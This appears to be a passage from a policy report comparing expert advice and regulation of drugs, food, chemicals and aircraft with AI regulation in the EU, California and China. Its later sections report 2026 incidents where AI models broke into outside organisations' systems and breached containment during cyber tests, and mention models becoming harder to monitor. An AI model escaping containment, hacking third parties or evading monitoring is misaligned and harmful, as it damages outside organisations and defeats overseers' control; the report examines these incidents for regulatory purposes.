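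In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke described four roles for experts. A pure scientist publishes research and takes no interest in how people use it. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy, which narrows the choice. An honest broker widens the choice, or at least clarifies it, by setting out the alternatives and what the evidence implies for each. Pielke thought the first two roles suited questions where people agreed on values and the science was fairly certain. Where people disagreed and the science was uncertain, he thought experts should choose openly between advocacy and brokering. He especially criticized experts who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

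In Pielke's scheme, OTA, with its lists of options, is close to a pure honest broker. Southwood's group looked like a science arbiter, but its advice on baby food contained a choice about acceptable risk that readers could not see and so could not question. The scheme explains this failure better than the three conditions do. It also fits the first Covid report, in which advisers who all thought alike had no range of options to offer.

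Experts don't fully control their role, though. Carter answered a factual question about missile defence, and the programme's supporters treated him as an opponent. Even a list of options reflects someone's view of what is worth listing. Brokering also takes time and skill. When officials have eleven days before a developer publishes a model's weights, one clear warning and two or three workable responses may help them more than a complete survey. An AI institute with good evidence that a model is dangerous should probably say so plainly, and keep that judgement separate from any view about whether to restrict the model.

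### What evidence public comments bring to US regulators

Officials also get evidence from anyone who chooses to send it. Before a US agency issues a rule, it must usually publish a draft, invite public comments and consider them. It can also request information before drafting a rule. Many critics of the AI industry fear that companies use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical material that only the companies can produce. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether the comments showed this happening in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026).

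The researchers collected 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. All were closely related to AI and led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to find every source that each comment cited. On a test set labelled by people, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and about four in five of its extractions were correct. Finally, the researchers compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for organisations that wrote several times.

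| Commenter | All citations, relative to businesses | Research articles, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | About 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | About 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Businesses cited mostly websites. The associations that often represent them cited more than three times as many legal sources and more than twice as many government sources, which suggests that companies leave the formal argument to their associations. About 42% of the research articles cited were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed when the commenters cited them. After the researchers' adjustments, no type of commenter relied on preprints significantly more than the others.

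Of the 779 commenters, 56% also cited their own work at least once, and just 38 of them made more than half of all such citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. So a regulator who worries about repeatedly hearing the same evidence from those who produced it should look at particular organisations, whatever their sector.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. That seems right for citations, but counting them can miss evidence that matters a great deal for AI. A developer could describe an unpublished test of its own model in detail without linking to anything, and the study would not count it as evidence. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which a study of comments does not cover.

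The researchers also used Pielke's roles, calling civil society groups "honest brokers" because they cited many kinds of source, and calling businesses "issue advocates". The data can't really support those labels, because the study did not record which policies a comment favoured, and an advocate can cite many sources for a single policy. The researchers also could not measure whether the citations influenced anyone. They mention Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to explain why they rejected it, which gives the commenter a written reason that most expert advice on AI never receives.

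### The international and presidential panels on AI

Several bodies now advise governments on AI as a whole. The table compares three of them by what they may offer, who receives it and whether the recipient must respond. It leaves out the EU's scientific panel, which can alert the regulator to particular models.

| Body | What it may offer | To whom | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | A summary of the evidence, without policy recommendations | Governments, mainly before international AI summits | No |
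| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | A yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | UN member states | No |
| US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) | Recommendations | The president | Yes, if the report is public and goes to the president |

Governments at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, agreed to support what became the International AI Safety Report. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contribute, and a panel with members from some 30 countries and several international organisations advises them. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between.

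The report is mainly valuable as a common starting point, because a legislator can cite it without relying on a developer or a campaign group. It is much less useful for decisions about particular models. For example, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 long before a yearly report could have mentioned it. The ban on recommendations is also stricter than OTA's practice. OTA compared the consequences of different policies for Congress, whereas a minister who reads Bengio's report still needs someone to work out the options for their country.

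The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. It presents its yearly report at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The wide membership should make its work more legitimate to countries that build no frontier models and had little part in earlier discussions. But the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, voted against appointing the members. The panel's mandate also excludes military uses, which will make it harder to advise on hacking tools that both criminals and armed forces can use.

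PCAST is much closer to people with power. It advises the president and recommends ways to strengthen American leadership in science and technology (The White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026). In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force has commissioned a report on AI risks from PCAST. The task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and began work with a 120-day clock (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Counted from then, the 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

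Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, when a presidential advisory committee submits a public report to the president, he or a delegate has one year to tell Congress what he proposes to do about its recommendations, or why he will do nothing. An explanation for doing nothing would count as a recorded choice not to act. However, the duty to reply might not apply if PCAST delivers its report only to the task force or if the report stays secret. A president who used the full year could also be replying to a description of AI models several generations old.

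## Weighing evidence inside a regulator: drugs, food, chemicals and aircraft

Most people who receive advice on AI can ignore it. Regulators of drugs, food, chemicals and aircraft have less freedom, because the law usually specifies what evidence they must consider and sometimes when they must decide. They have still made serious mistakes, and in two of the best documented cases, over asbestos and the Boeing 737 MAX, the regulator already had strong evidence of danger.

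### Drugs: the company has to prove its case

Since 1962, US law has required a company to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies, that a new drug works. The company must also show that the drug is safe. If the evidence is weak or late, the drug stays off the market. Most AI developers, by contrast, can release a model unless an authority finds both a reason and a legal power to stop them. The FDA can still use the result of a late drug trial because the sale has to wait for it, while a late test of an AI model may arrive after the decision has been made. Delaying a drug harms patients who would have benefited from it, which is why critics have long accused the agency of excessive caution.

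Companies also have to fix their trial plan before they see the data. The plan names a primary endpoint, which is the main outcome for judging the drug, such as survival after two years, and sets out how statisticians will analyse it. The FDA often discusses the plan with the company in advance. Without a fixed plan, a company could measure 20 outcomes and report the one that looked best. If a useless drug had a 5% chance of appearing to work on each outcome, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 64% chance of appearing to work on at least one.

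The FDA also works to deadlines. Under agreements linked to the fees that companies pay, after an initial 60-day check, it aims to review a standard application for a new active ingredient within ten months and a priority one within six. It then approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing what is wrong with the application. The agency sometimes misses its target, but it can't quietly forget an application, because the company is waiting to sell the drug and will complain. Officials rarely face similar pressure to respond to a finding that an AI model is dangerous, because the developer can already sell the model and may well prefer that they never reply.

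For difficult cases, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to vote, normally in public, on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The vote does not bind the agency. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) compared votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with what the agency did next. The FDA made a stricter decision after 23% of favourable votes and a looser one after 19% of unfavourable votes, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings of the drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The first row of the table comes from the earlier study and the others from the later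 one.

| Votes | Favourable votes the FDA followed | Unfavourable votes the FDA followed |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, new uses and safety actions, 2008–2015 | 77% | 81% |
| New drugs, 2010–2021, one year after the vote | 85% (127 of 149) | 88% (58 of 66) |
| New drugs, 2010–2021, as of November 2022 | 97% (142 of 147) | 67% (40 of 60) |
| New uses of approved drugs, 2010–2021, as of November 2022 | 92% (33 of 36) | 86% (18 of 21) |

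The two rows on new drugs differ mainly because the FDA approved more of the drugs after the first year. The later count also leaves out eight votes that a second meeting replaced. Among the drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. New trial results may have arrived in that time, so a late approval doesn't necessarily mean the agency overruled its advisers. But it seldom reconvened a committee to review any new evidence.

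High agreement does not prove that the votes change decisions because, as Daval and colleagues point out, the advisers may be predicting what the agency was going to do anyway, or the agency may arrange the meeting to favour the answer it wants. The votes probably matter more as a public record. In November 2020 a committee voted almost unanimously against aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug with one encouraging trial and one failed one. The FDA approved it seven months later on a different measure, how well it removed a protein from the brain, which officials thought reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Anyone could compare the approval with the vote and with the trials' original endpoint. Three committee members resigned, and Congress investigated.

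The FDA can avoid such embarrassment by not asking for a vote. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) reports that the share of each year's newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. The agency must give written reasons when it approves a new drug without consulting a committee, according to Public Citizen's *FDA Increasingly Reluctant to Seek Input From External Experts*, but that duty evidently did little to stop the decline.

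The evidence is less clear on how the agency treats warnings about drugs already on sale. BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* reports that in the earlier study, the agency did not follow 48% of the committees' votes on safety, mostly by doing less than they wanted. Daval and colleagues found that it departed from only three of 26 such votes. Both samples are small, and the studies covered different years and probably different committees.

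### Food: one body assesses and another decides

The European Union created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002, after the BSE crisis, to assess risks in food. The European Commission and the member states decide what to do about those risks. They must take EFSA's opinions into account, but they may also consider factors such as cost, ethics and whether a rule is enforceable. When the science is uncertain, the precautionary principle allows them to act provisionally.

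In May 2021 EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide, a white colouring used in sweets and sauces, safe as a food additive. It could not rule out damage to DNA and so could not set a safe daily intake, although it had not shown that the colouring harmed anyone. The European Commission banned the additive from food in January 2022. British and Canadian assessors considered the same concerns, found the evidence unconvincing and left the additive on sale.

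The decision on the weedkiller glyphosate was more political. In 2023 EFSA reported some gaps in the data but no critical areas of concern. Member states could not reach the required majority either for or against renewing its approval, which was due to expire that December, so the Commission renewed it for ten years. In 2017 member states had agreed to only five years, after a similarly reassuring opinion from EFSA. The difference between five and ten years came mostly from politics.

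The arrangement mainly protects the assessment. A commissioner who wants to keep a product on sale can't change EFSA's published opinion, and EFSA's scientists don't have to defend the Commission's decision. For additives and genetically modified foods, the Commission must explain any departure from EFSA's opinion. If Southwood's advice on BSE had gone through a system like this, his group would have had less reason to mix its view of the risk with its view of which precautions were worth taking.

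The split slows decisions and limits useful discussion between assessors and decision-makers. For a new additive, the law gives EFSA nine months to deliver its opinion and the Commission another nine to propose a rule. EFSA answers the questions it receives, so an opinion on a colouring may leave out the risks of whatever manufacturers would use instead. Politicians can also avoid responsibility for a choice about acceptable risk by presenting it as a scientific result.

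CAISI plays roughly the same role for AI in the United States as EFSA does for food in the European Union, assessing risks and leaving decisions to others. EU decision-makers must take EFSA's assessments into account, but no American official had a legal duty to consider CAISI's findings on Claude Fable 5.

### Chemicals: strong evidence that failed the legal test

In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned almost all products containing asbestos, after working on the rule for ten years. A panel had reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency had concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings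 v. EPA*.

The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. But the Toxic Substances Control Act allowed the EPA to use only the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately, and it required courts to strike down any rule not supported by "substantial evidence". The EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation. Because it believed that no level of exposure was safe, it had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save, or what they would cost. The judges replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. Without those calculations, the agency could not show that a milder measure would be inadequate.

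They found other gaps. The EPA had revealed one of its methods for estimating exposure only after the public hearings closed. It had not assessed the dangers of substitutes, although some were known to cause cancer. It had also weakened its own case by stopping its calculations at the year 2000, which left out many of the later deaths that the ban would prevent. The cost per life saved also varied widely between products. The whole ban would cost between $2 million and $5 million for each life saved, but the part covering asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each.

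The court still let the EPA ban asbestos products that manufacturers had already abandoned. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1992), the agency asked the court to clarify what this meant for the first stage of the ban, which covered products such as roofing felt and floor tiles. Rothschild (2024) recounts that the agency then stopped trying to prohibit chemicals under the act, which people came to regard as having no practical effect. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported.

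The court was right that the EPA had skipped a step the law required, but an agency that has to estimate the cost of every milder measure for dozens of products can spend years on the comparison while people continue to breathe the dust. Under a similar law, an authority that wanted to withdraw an AI model would have to show that a stronger filter, or restricting sales to vetted customers, would not be enough. A capability test with the safeguards switched off can't show that. Testers would need to try the milder options too, and they can plan for this only if someone has checked what the law requires before testing starts.

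### Aircraft: a forecast of 15 crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, issued an emergency directive that reminded crews of an existing procedure for regaining control.

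In an analysis dated 3 December, FAA staff then forecast that without a software fix there would be 15.4 more crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. That meant about one crash every two years, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying.

The FAA had to issue at least a directive to airlines if it forecast more than 0.02 crashes for a fleet. The analysis forecast 15.4, which is 770 times the threshold, but the FAA had issued its directive almost four weeks earlier. The agency later explained that it had used the analysis to validate that step, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The analysis had very little value of information, because any forecast above the threshold required the same minimum action, and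 the FAA had already taken it.

Officials also expected Boeing to fix the software by July 2019 and pilots to cope until then, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system."

A rough calculation shows why waiting could have seemed reasonable. The forecast covered some 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, but only about 400 would be flying in the seven months before the fix. If the risk was proportional to the number of aircraft in service, the chance of a crash in that period was about one in 40. That figure depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. If the true figure was one in ten, the chance of a crash before July was more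 than one in five.

Boeing had evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure, long enough to lose a real aircraft. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about the test. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report was written by Democratic staff and is harshly critical of both organisations, but these details come largely from Boeing's own documents.

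Congress later ordered an outside review of the FAA's method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the agency's guidance considered only single best estimates of risk, not a range, and that nobody independent routinely checked the analyses. The FAA would not discuss the MAX forecast with the reviewers. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that in a different analysis he once chose one in 100 as the figure for pilot error, after several pilots gave him wildly different guesses. If the managers of the MAX case had seen a range from one in 40 to one in five, they would at least have had to discuss which estimates were more credible.

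On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet on 13 March, after every other major regulator had done so, according to West Hawaii Today's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023). FAA engineers had estimated a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days. Officials set that estimate aside because it rested on too little flight data to go through management review, according to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*. CNN (2023) reported that the US Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2023 that the FAA normally waited for detailed data, but called its processes "outdated". The inspector general also asked the agency to document how it makes urgent decisions such as groundings, according to HSToday.

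Boeing had to show that the MAX met the safety rules before it entered service. Once airlines were flying it, the burden of proof shifted, and FAA officials wanted strong evidence of a common fault before they would ground it. Other regulators grounded the aircraft while they waited for the data.

### How regulatory science differs from research

When evidence is inconclusive, a regulator can wait for more, as a university researcher can, but the product usually stays on sale, or off it, in the meantime. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993), an analysis of how American agencies use expert advice, draws several contrasts between university research and regulation, including this one. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, first set out the comparison in her 1990 book *The Fifth Branch*.

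Researchers look for original and significant results, publish them and answer to their peers, whereas regulatory scientists look for results that bear on a policy. Regulatory scientists work mostly in government and industry, often leave their studies unpublished, and have to meet deadlines set by statutes or politics. They answer to legislatures, courts and the press, so their work must meet legal standards as well as scientific ones, as the EPA discovered over asbestos. Tests of dangerous capabilities closely resemble regulatory science, including in their secrecy and their short deadlines, such as the eleven days available for Kimi K3.

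Jasanoff argued that regulatory science is unusually easy to attack because its methods are often new, the relevant studies cross several disciplines, and companies and campaigners have strong reasons to look for flaws in results they dislike. Scientists in these disputes also have to make some policy judgements, such as whether to worry more about false alarms or missed dangers. So she doubted that anyone could settle the science completely before the politics began, and thought court-like hearings made the disputes worse.

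She compared four American cases. In the late 1970s the EPA's advisers criticised the science behind a planned limit on ozone. The agency turned to a more sympathetic panel and insisted that some of the disputed questions were matters of policy, which led to a lawsuit. For the next review, it consulted its advisers at least twice, once on the summary of the science and once on the reasons for the proposed limit. It also let them discuss questions on the border between science and policy, such as what counts as an adverse health effect. They eventually supported a risk assessment method that had troubled the earlier panel.

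The case of Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on fruit, went badly. EPA staff thought it posed a significant cancer risk, but a scientific panel, acting rather like a court, rejected all the animal studies. The EPA then asked the manufacturer for new tests, which appeared to confirm the danger. By then an environmental group had published its own alarming assessment, and the public believed the group. The manufacturer withdrew the product under consumer pressure.

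In one of the other two cases, an FDA panel on sulfites, a food preservative, heard from industry and consumers before recommending a partial ban that met little opposition. In the other, a panel of three scientist-judges asked for more tests of the sweetener aspartame, but the agency approved it anyway.

Jasanoff's four cases, which she chose herself, can illustrate her theory but not test it. Sulfites were also an easier problem, because they mostly endangered people with a known sensitivity. Negotiators may also reach agreement at the expense of people who aren't in the room. Still, her advice is more moderate than her theory might suggest. She wanted scientists to keep a separate institutional role while talking to officials about questions that mix science and policy. A separate assessor like EFSA can do this if it and the officials talk before either side settles on a position. The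 second ozone review is a good model for AI testers, who could meet officials once about the test plan and again about the draft result. In 2026 the White House did nearly the opposite when it told CAISI to stay out of meetings between agencies.

### What AI regulation has and lacks

The table compares these arrangements with the regulation of AI in December 2026.

| Feature | A clear example | AI regulation |
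|---|---|---|
| The company must prove its case before release | New drugs | Mostly lacking, though China has pass marks for chatbots |
| The measure of success is fixed before the test | Endpoints of drug trials | Partly present, mostly in developers' own frameworks and often vague |
| Assessors have a right to the evidence | FDA reviewers of drug applications | Mostly lacking in the US and UK, where access to unreleased models is voluntary |
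| Outside experts vote in public on a product | FDA advisory committees | Lacking |
| A decision is due by a certain date | Drug applications | Mostly lacking. The US scheme allows up to 30 days' early access but does not require a decision |
| Officials must explain why they depart from the assessment | EU rules on food additives | Mostly lacking |
| An authority can stop a product already in use | The grounding of the 737 MAX | Partly present, as the export controls on Fable 5 showed |
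| Companies must report incidents | Airliner faults and drug side effects | Partly present in the EU, some US states and a US federal mandate with no stated penalties |

The missing requirement in the first row explains several of the others. A developer that doesn't need permission doesn't apply for it, so no deadline starts and nobody is waiting for an answer.

Many people in the industry object that AI models change too fast for anything like drug review, and they have a point about the timetable. A ten-month review of Claude Fable 5 that began in June 2026 would end in April 2027. Anthropic launched two more models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, in September. Open models have recently matched closed ones on cyber tasks within four to seven months, so people could probably download a model with similar hacking skills before the review ended.

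But an authority could adopt drug regulation's burden of proof without its timetable. Drug development is slow largely because trials have to follow patients for months or years. Most AI tests take days or weeks, even when AISI's staff go on to full red teaming. A regulator could require developers to prove their case and give itself 30 days to answer.

The FDA allows some changes to approved products without treating the result as a new product. Flu vaccine makers update the strains each year without repeating large efficacy trials. Since 2022, makers of medical devices, including devices that use AI, have been able to seek approval for a plan of future changes, then make those changes without a new application. An AI regulator could approve a model together with a plan for updates and ask for a full review only when an update went beyond the plan.

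The 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. The FAA certified the plane as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. Boeing finished its analysis of possible failures, then changed MCAS during flight tests without redoing the analysis. It can be even harder to tell which old results are obsolete after a change to an AI model, because training for one skill may improve another. A regulator would need to run quick, broad tests on every update, and slower ones whenever the scores changed. AISI has not yet established how reliably quick tests catch what slower ones would find.

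Human uplift studies may take longer than 30 days. For these, the regulator could borrow from the FDA's accelerated approvals, which let a company sell a drug on early evidence while it completes further trials. A developer could sell access to a model on similar terms, and the regulator could withdraw permission if the study's results were bad. This would not work for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

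## Acting under a statute: the European Union, US states and China

The European Union, California, New York and China have all passed binding rules on testing AI or reporting its risks, though few AI laws give officials as much power as the FDA has over new medicines. The rules differ most in what happens after a bad result. In China, a chatbot that scores below a pass mark can't launch. The EU's AI Office can make a developer withdraw a model, but it isn't required to, whatever the model scores. California can fine a developer for lying about a bad result, but its frontier AI law doesn't let it keep the model off the market.

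| Question | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test? | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators. The AI Office can also run its own | The developer | The company offering the service, or a firm it hires. Officials also run checks |
| Who sets the pass mark? | The developer, in a framework that officials can read and challenge | The developer, in a published framework | A national standard |
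| What triggers action? | Officials' judgement that a risk is serious, or a breach of the rules | A missing report, a false statement or a breach of the developer's own framework | A score below the pass mark |
| What can officials do? | Demand information, access, safeguards or withdrawal, and impose fines | Ask a court for a fine | Refuse registration, order corrections or suspend the service |
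| What have they done so far? | Sent OpenAI and Anthropic two rounds of questions | Collected reports, with a first public summary due from January 2027 | Registered more than 600 services by November 2025 |

### From an alert to a withdrawal in the EU

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations normally fall into this category. The European Commission can also add models trained with fewer operations, partly on the basis of capability tests.

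The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office's powers are meant to escalate from asking questions to running tests to issuing orders.

Outside scientists can prompt the Office to start. *Article 90* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, allows a scientific panel to send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. According to the Commission, the panel has 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity for two years. A majority of them must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 experts must agree. The Commission can then decide whether to use its powers. It has to tell the member states' representatives about any measures it takes, but Article 90 doesn't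 require it to answer the panel. By contrast, the Commission must explain any departure from the opinions of EFSA's scientists on food additives.

The Office can also ask the developer for documents and other information, including its test results. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must give a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf, which gives its scientists a way to see evidence that a developer hasn't published.

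The Office can then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. If the Office only wants to check whether a developer is obeying the rules, it has to request information first. It can skip that step and ask for access immediately when it is investigating a systemic risk.

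Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer comply with certain duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. The developer can also offer its own remedies, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case.

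Oddly, Article 93 sets a more explicit test for new safeguards than for withdrawal. The Commission can require safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but it can request a withdrawal wherever that is "necessary and appropriate".

The Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex (2024), also gives developers the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product safety checks. That regulation normally allows a company at least ten working days to respond before officials act, except in urgent cases. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 seven working days after releasing the model, so an authority could have stopped publication under these rules only by treating the case as urgent.

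### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The Commission provided more detail in the Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can use the Code to show that they are complying with the Act, while other developers have to show it another way.

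The Code covers four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It leaves each signatory to set its own pass mark for each risk. The signatory defines levels of risk, decides in advance which are acceptable, tests its model and compares the result with those levels. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory has to reduce it before going ahead. It must also give the AI Office its framework and a report on each model, including the tests and the reasons for releasing the model.

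A developer could still choose a very lenient level, but officials see the level and the result together and can question both, which makes these promises stronger than purely voluntary ones. The Code also addresses one of the faults Stelling and colleagues found in developers' frameworks, which was that nobody could tell who would make the final decision. One of its commitments requires developers to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

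Signatories must generally use independent outside evaluators as well, unless the model is as safe as one already on the market or they can't find anyone suitable. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on who should qualify. The criteria matter because developers usually choose their own evaluators.

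### The AI Office's first four months

The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit then had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

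The summer's incidents soon became its main test. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had broken into three other organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a cyber test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

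*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. The Office instead sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, officials asked whether the companies ran their models in environments the models couldn't break out of.

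In a second round of questions, the Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The scientific panel helped write the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which mentions no qualified alert. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The second set of answers arrived on 24 November, according to 黃 (2026) in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*.

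On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not found either company in breach or fined anyone.

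Four months is a long time to spend on letters when developers release new models every few weeks. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to support the full range of measures, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The criticism is fair, because a better-worded questionnaire can't replace a test. But the panel's part in the questions is encouraging because it brought scientists in before officials had settled on a position, much as the EPA did in its second ozone review.

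The Office may also find that the law doesn't cover these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks this exemption clearly covers the tests. An unnamed Commission official argued that the Act can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and noted that Hugging Face has European customers. People familiar with the case also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment.

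Scannell's reading is closer to the text. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not easily describe an accidental escape. The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better, because the exemption would otherwise protect a developer whose test harmed the public. Until a court decides, the Office's legal power is least certain in the area where it has the strongest evidence of danger.

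Amendments to the Act have not weakened the Office's powers to request information, test models or require measures. The Commission's edition of the Act, updated to 27 July 2026, marks no changes to Articles 91, 92 or 93, which set out those powers. Regulation 2026/1744 did change the schedule for several rules on high-risk AI systems, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Those rules now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

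### California and New York: a duty to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

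Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The narrow definition covers physical harm from a loss of control or from stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

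Most of the break-ins of summer 2026 probably fall outside that definition, because they injured nobody and the models mainly attacked or deceived outsiders. The EU's Code of Practice is broader and calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, within five days.

SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to order anything, even if a developer truthfully reports that its model is very dangerous. The attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a false statement, or breaks its own framework. The last of these grounds gives test results some legal force, because the state can sue a developer that commits in its framework to withhold a model that reaches a certain score and then releases it anyway.

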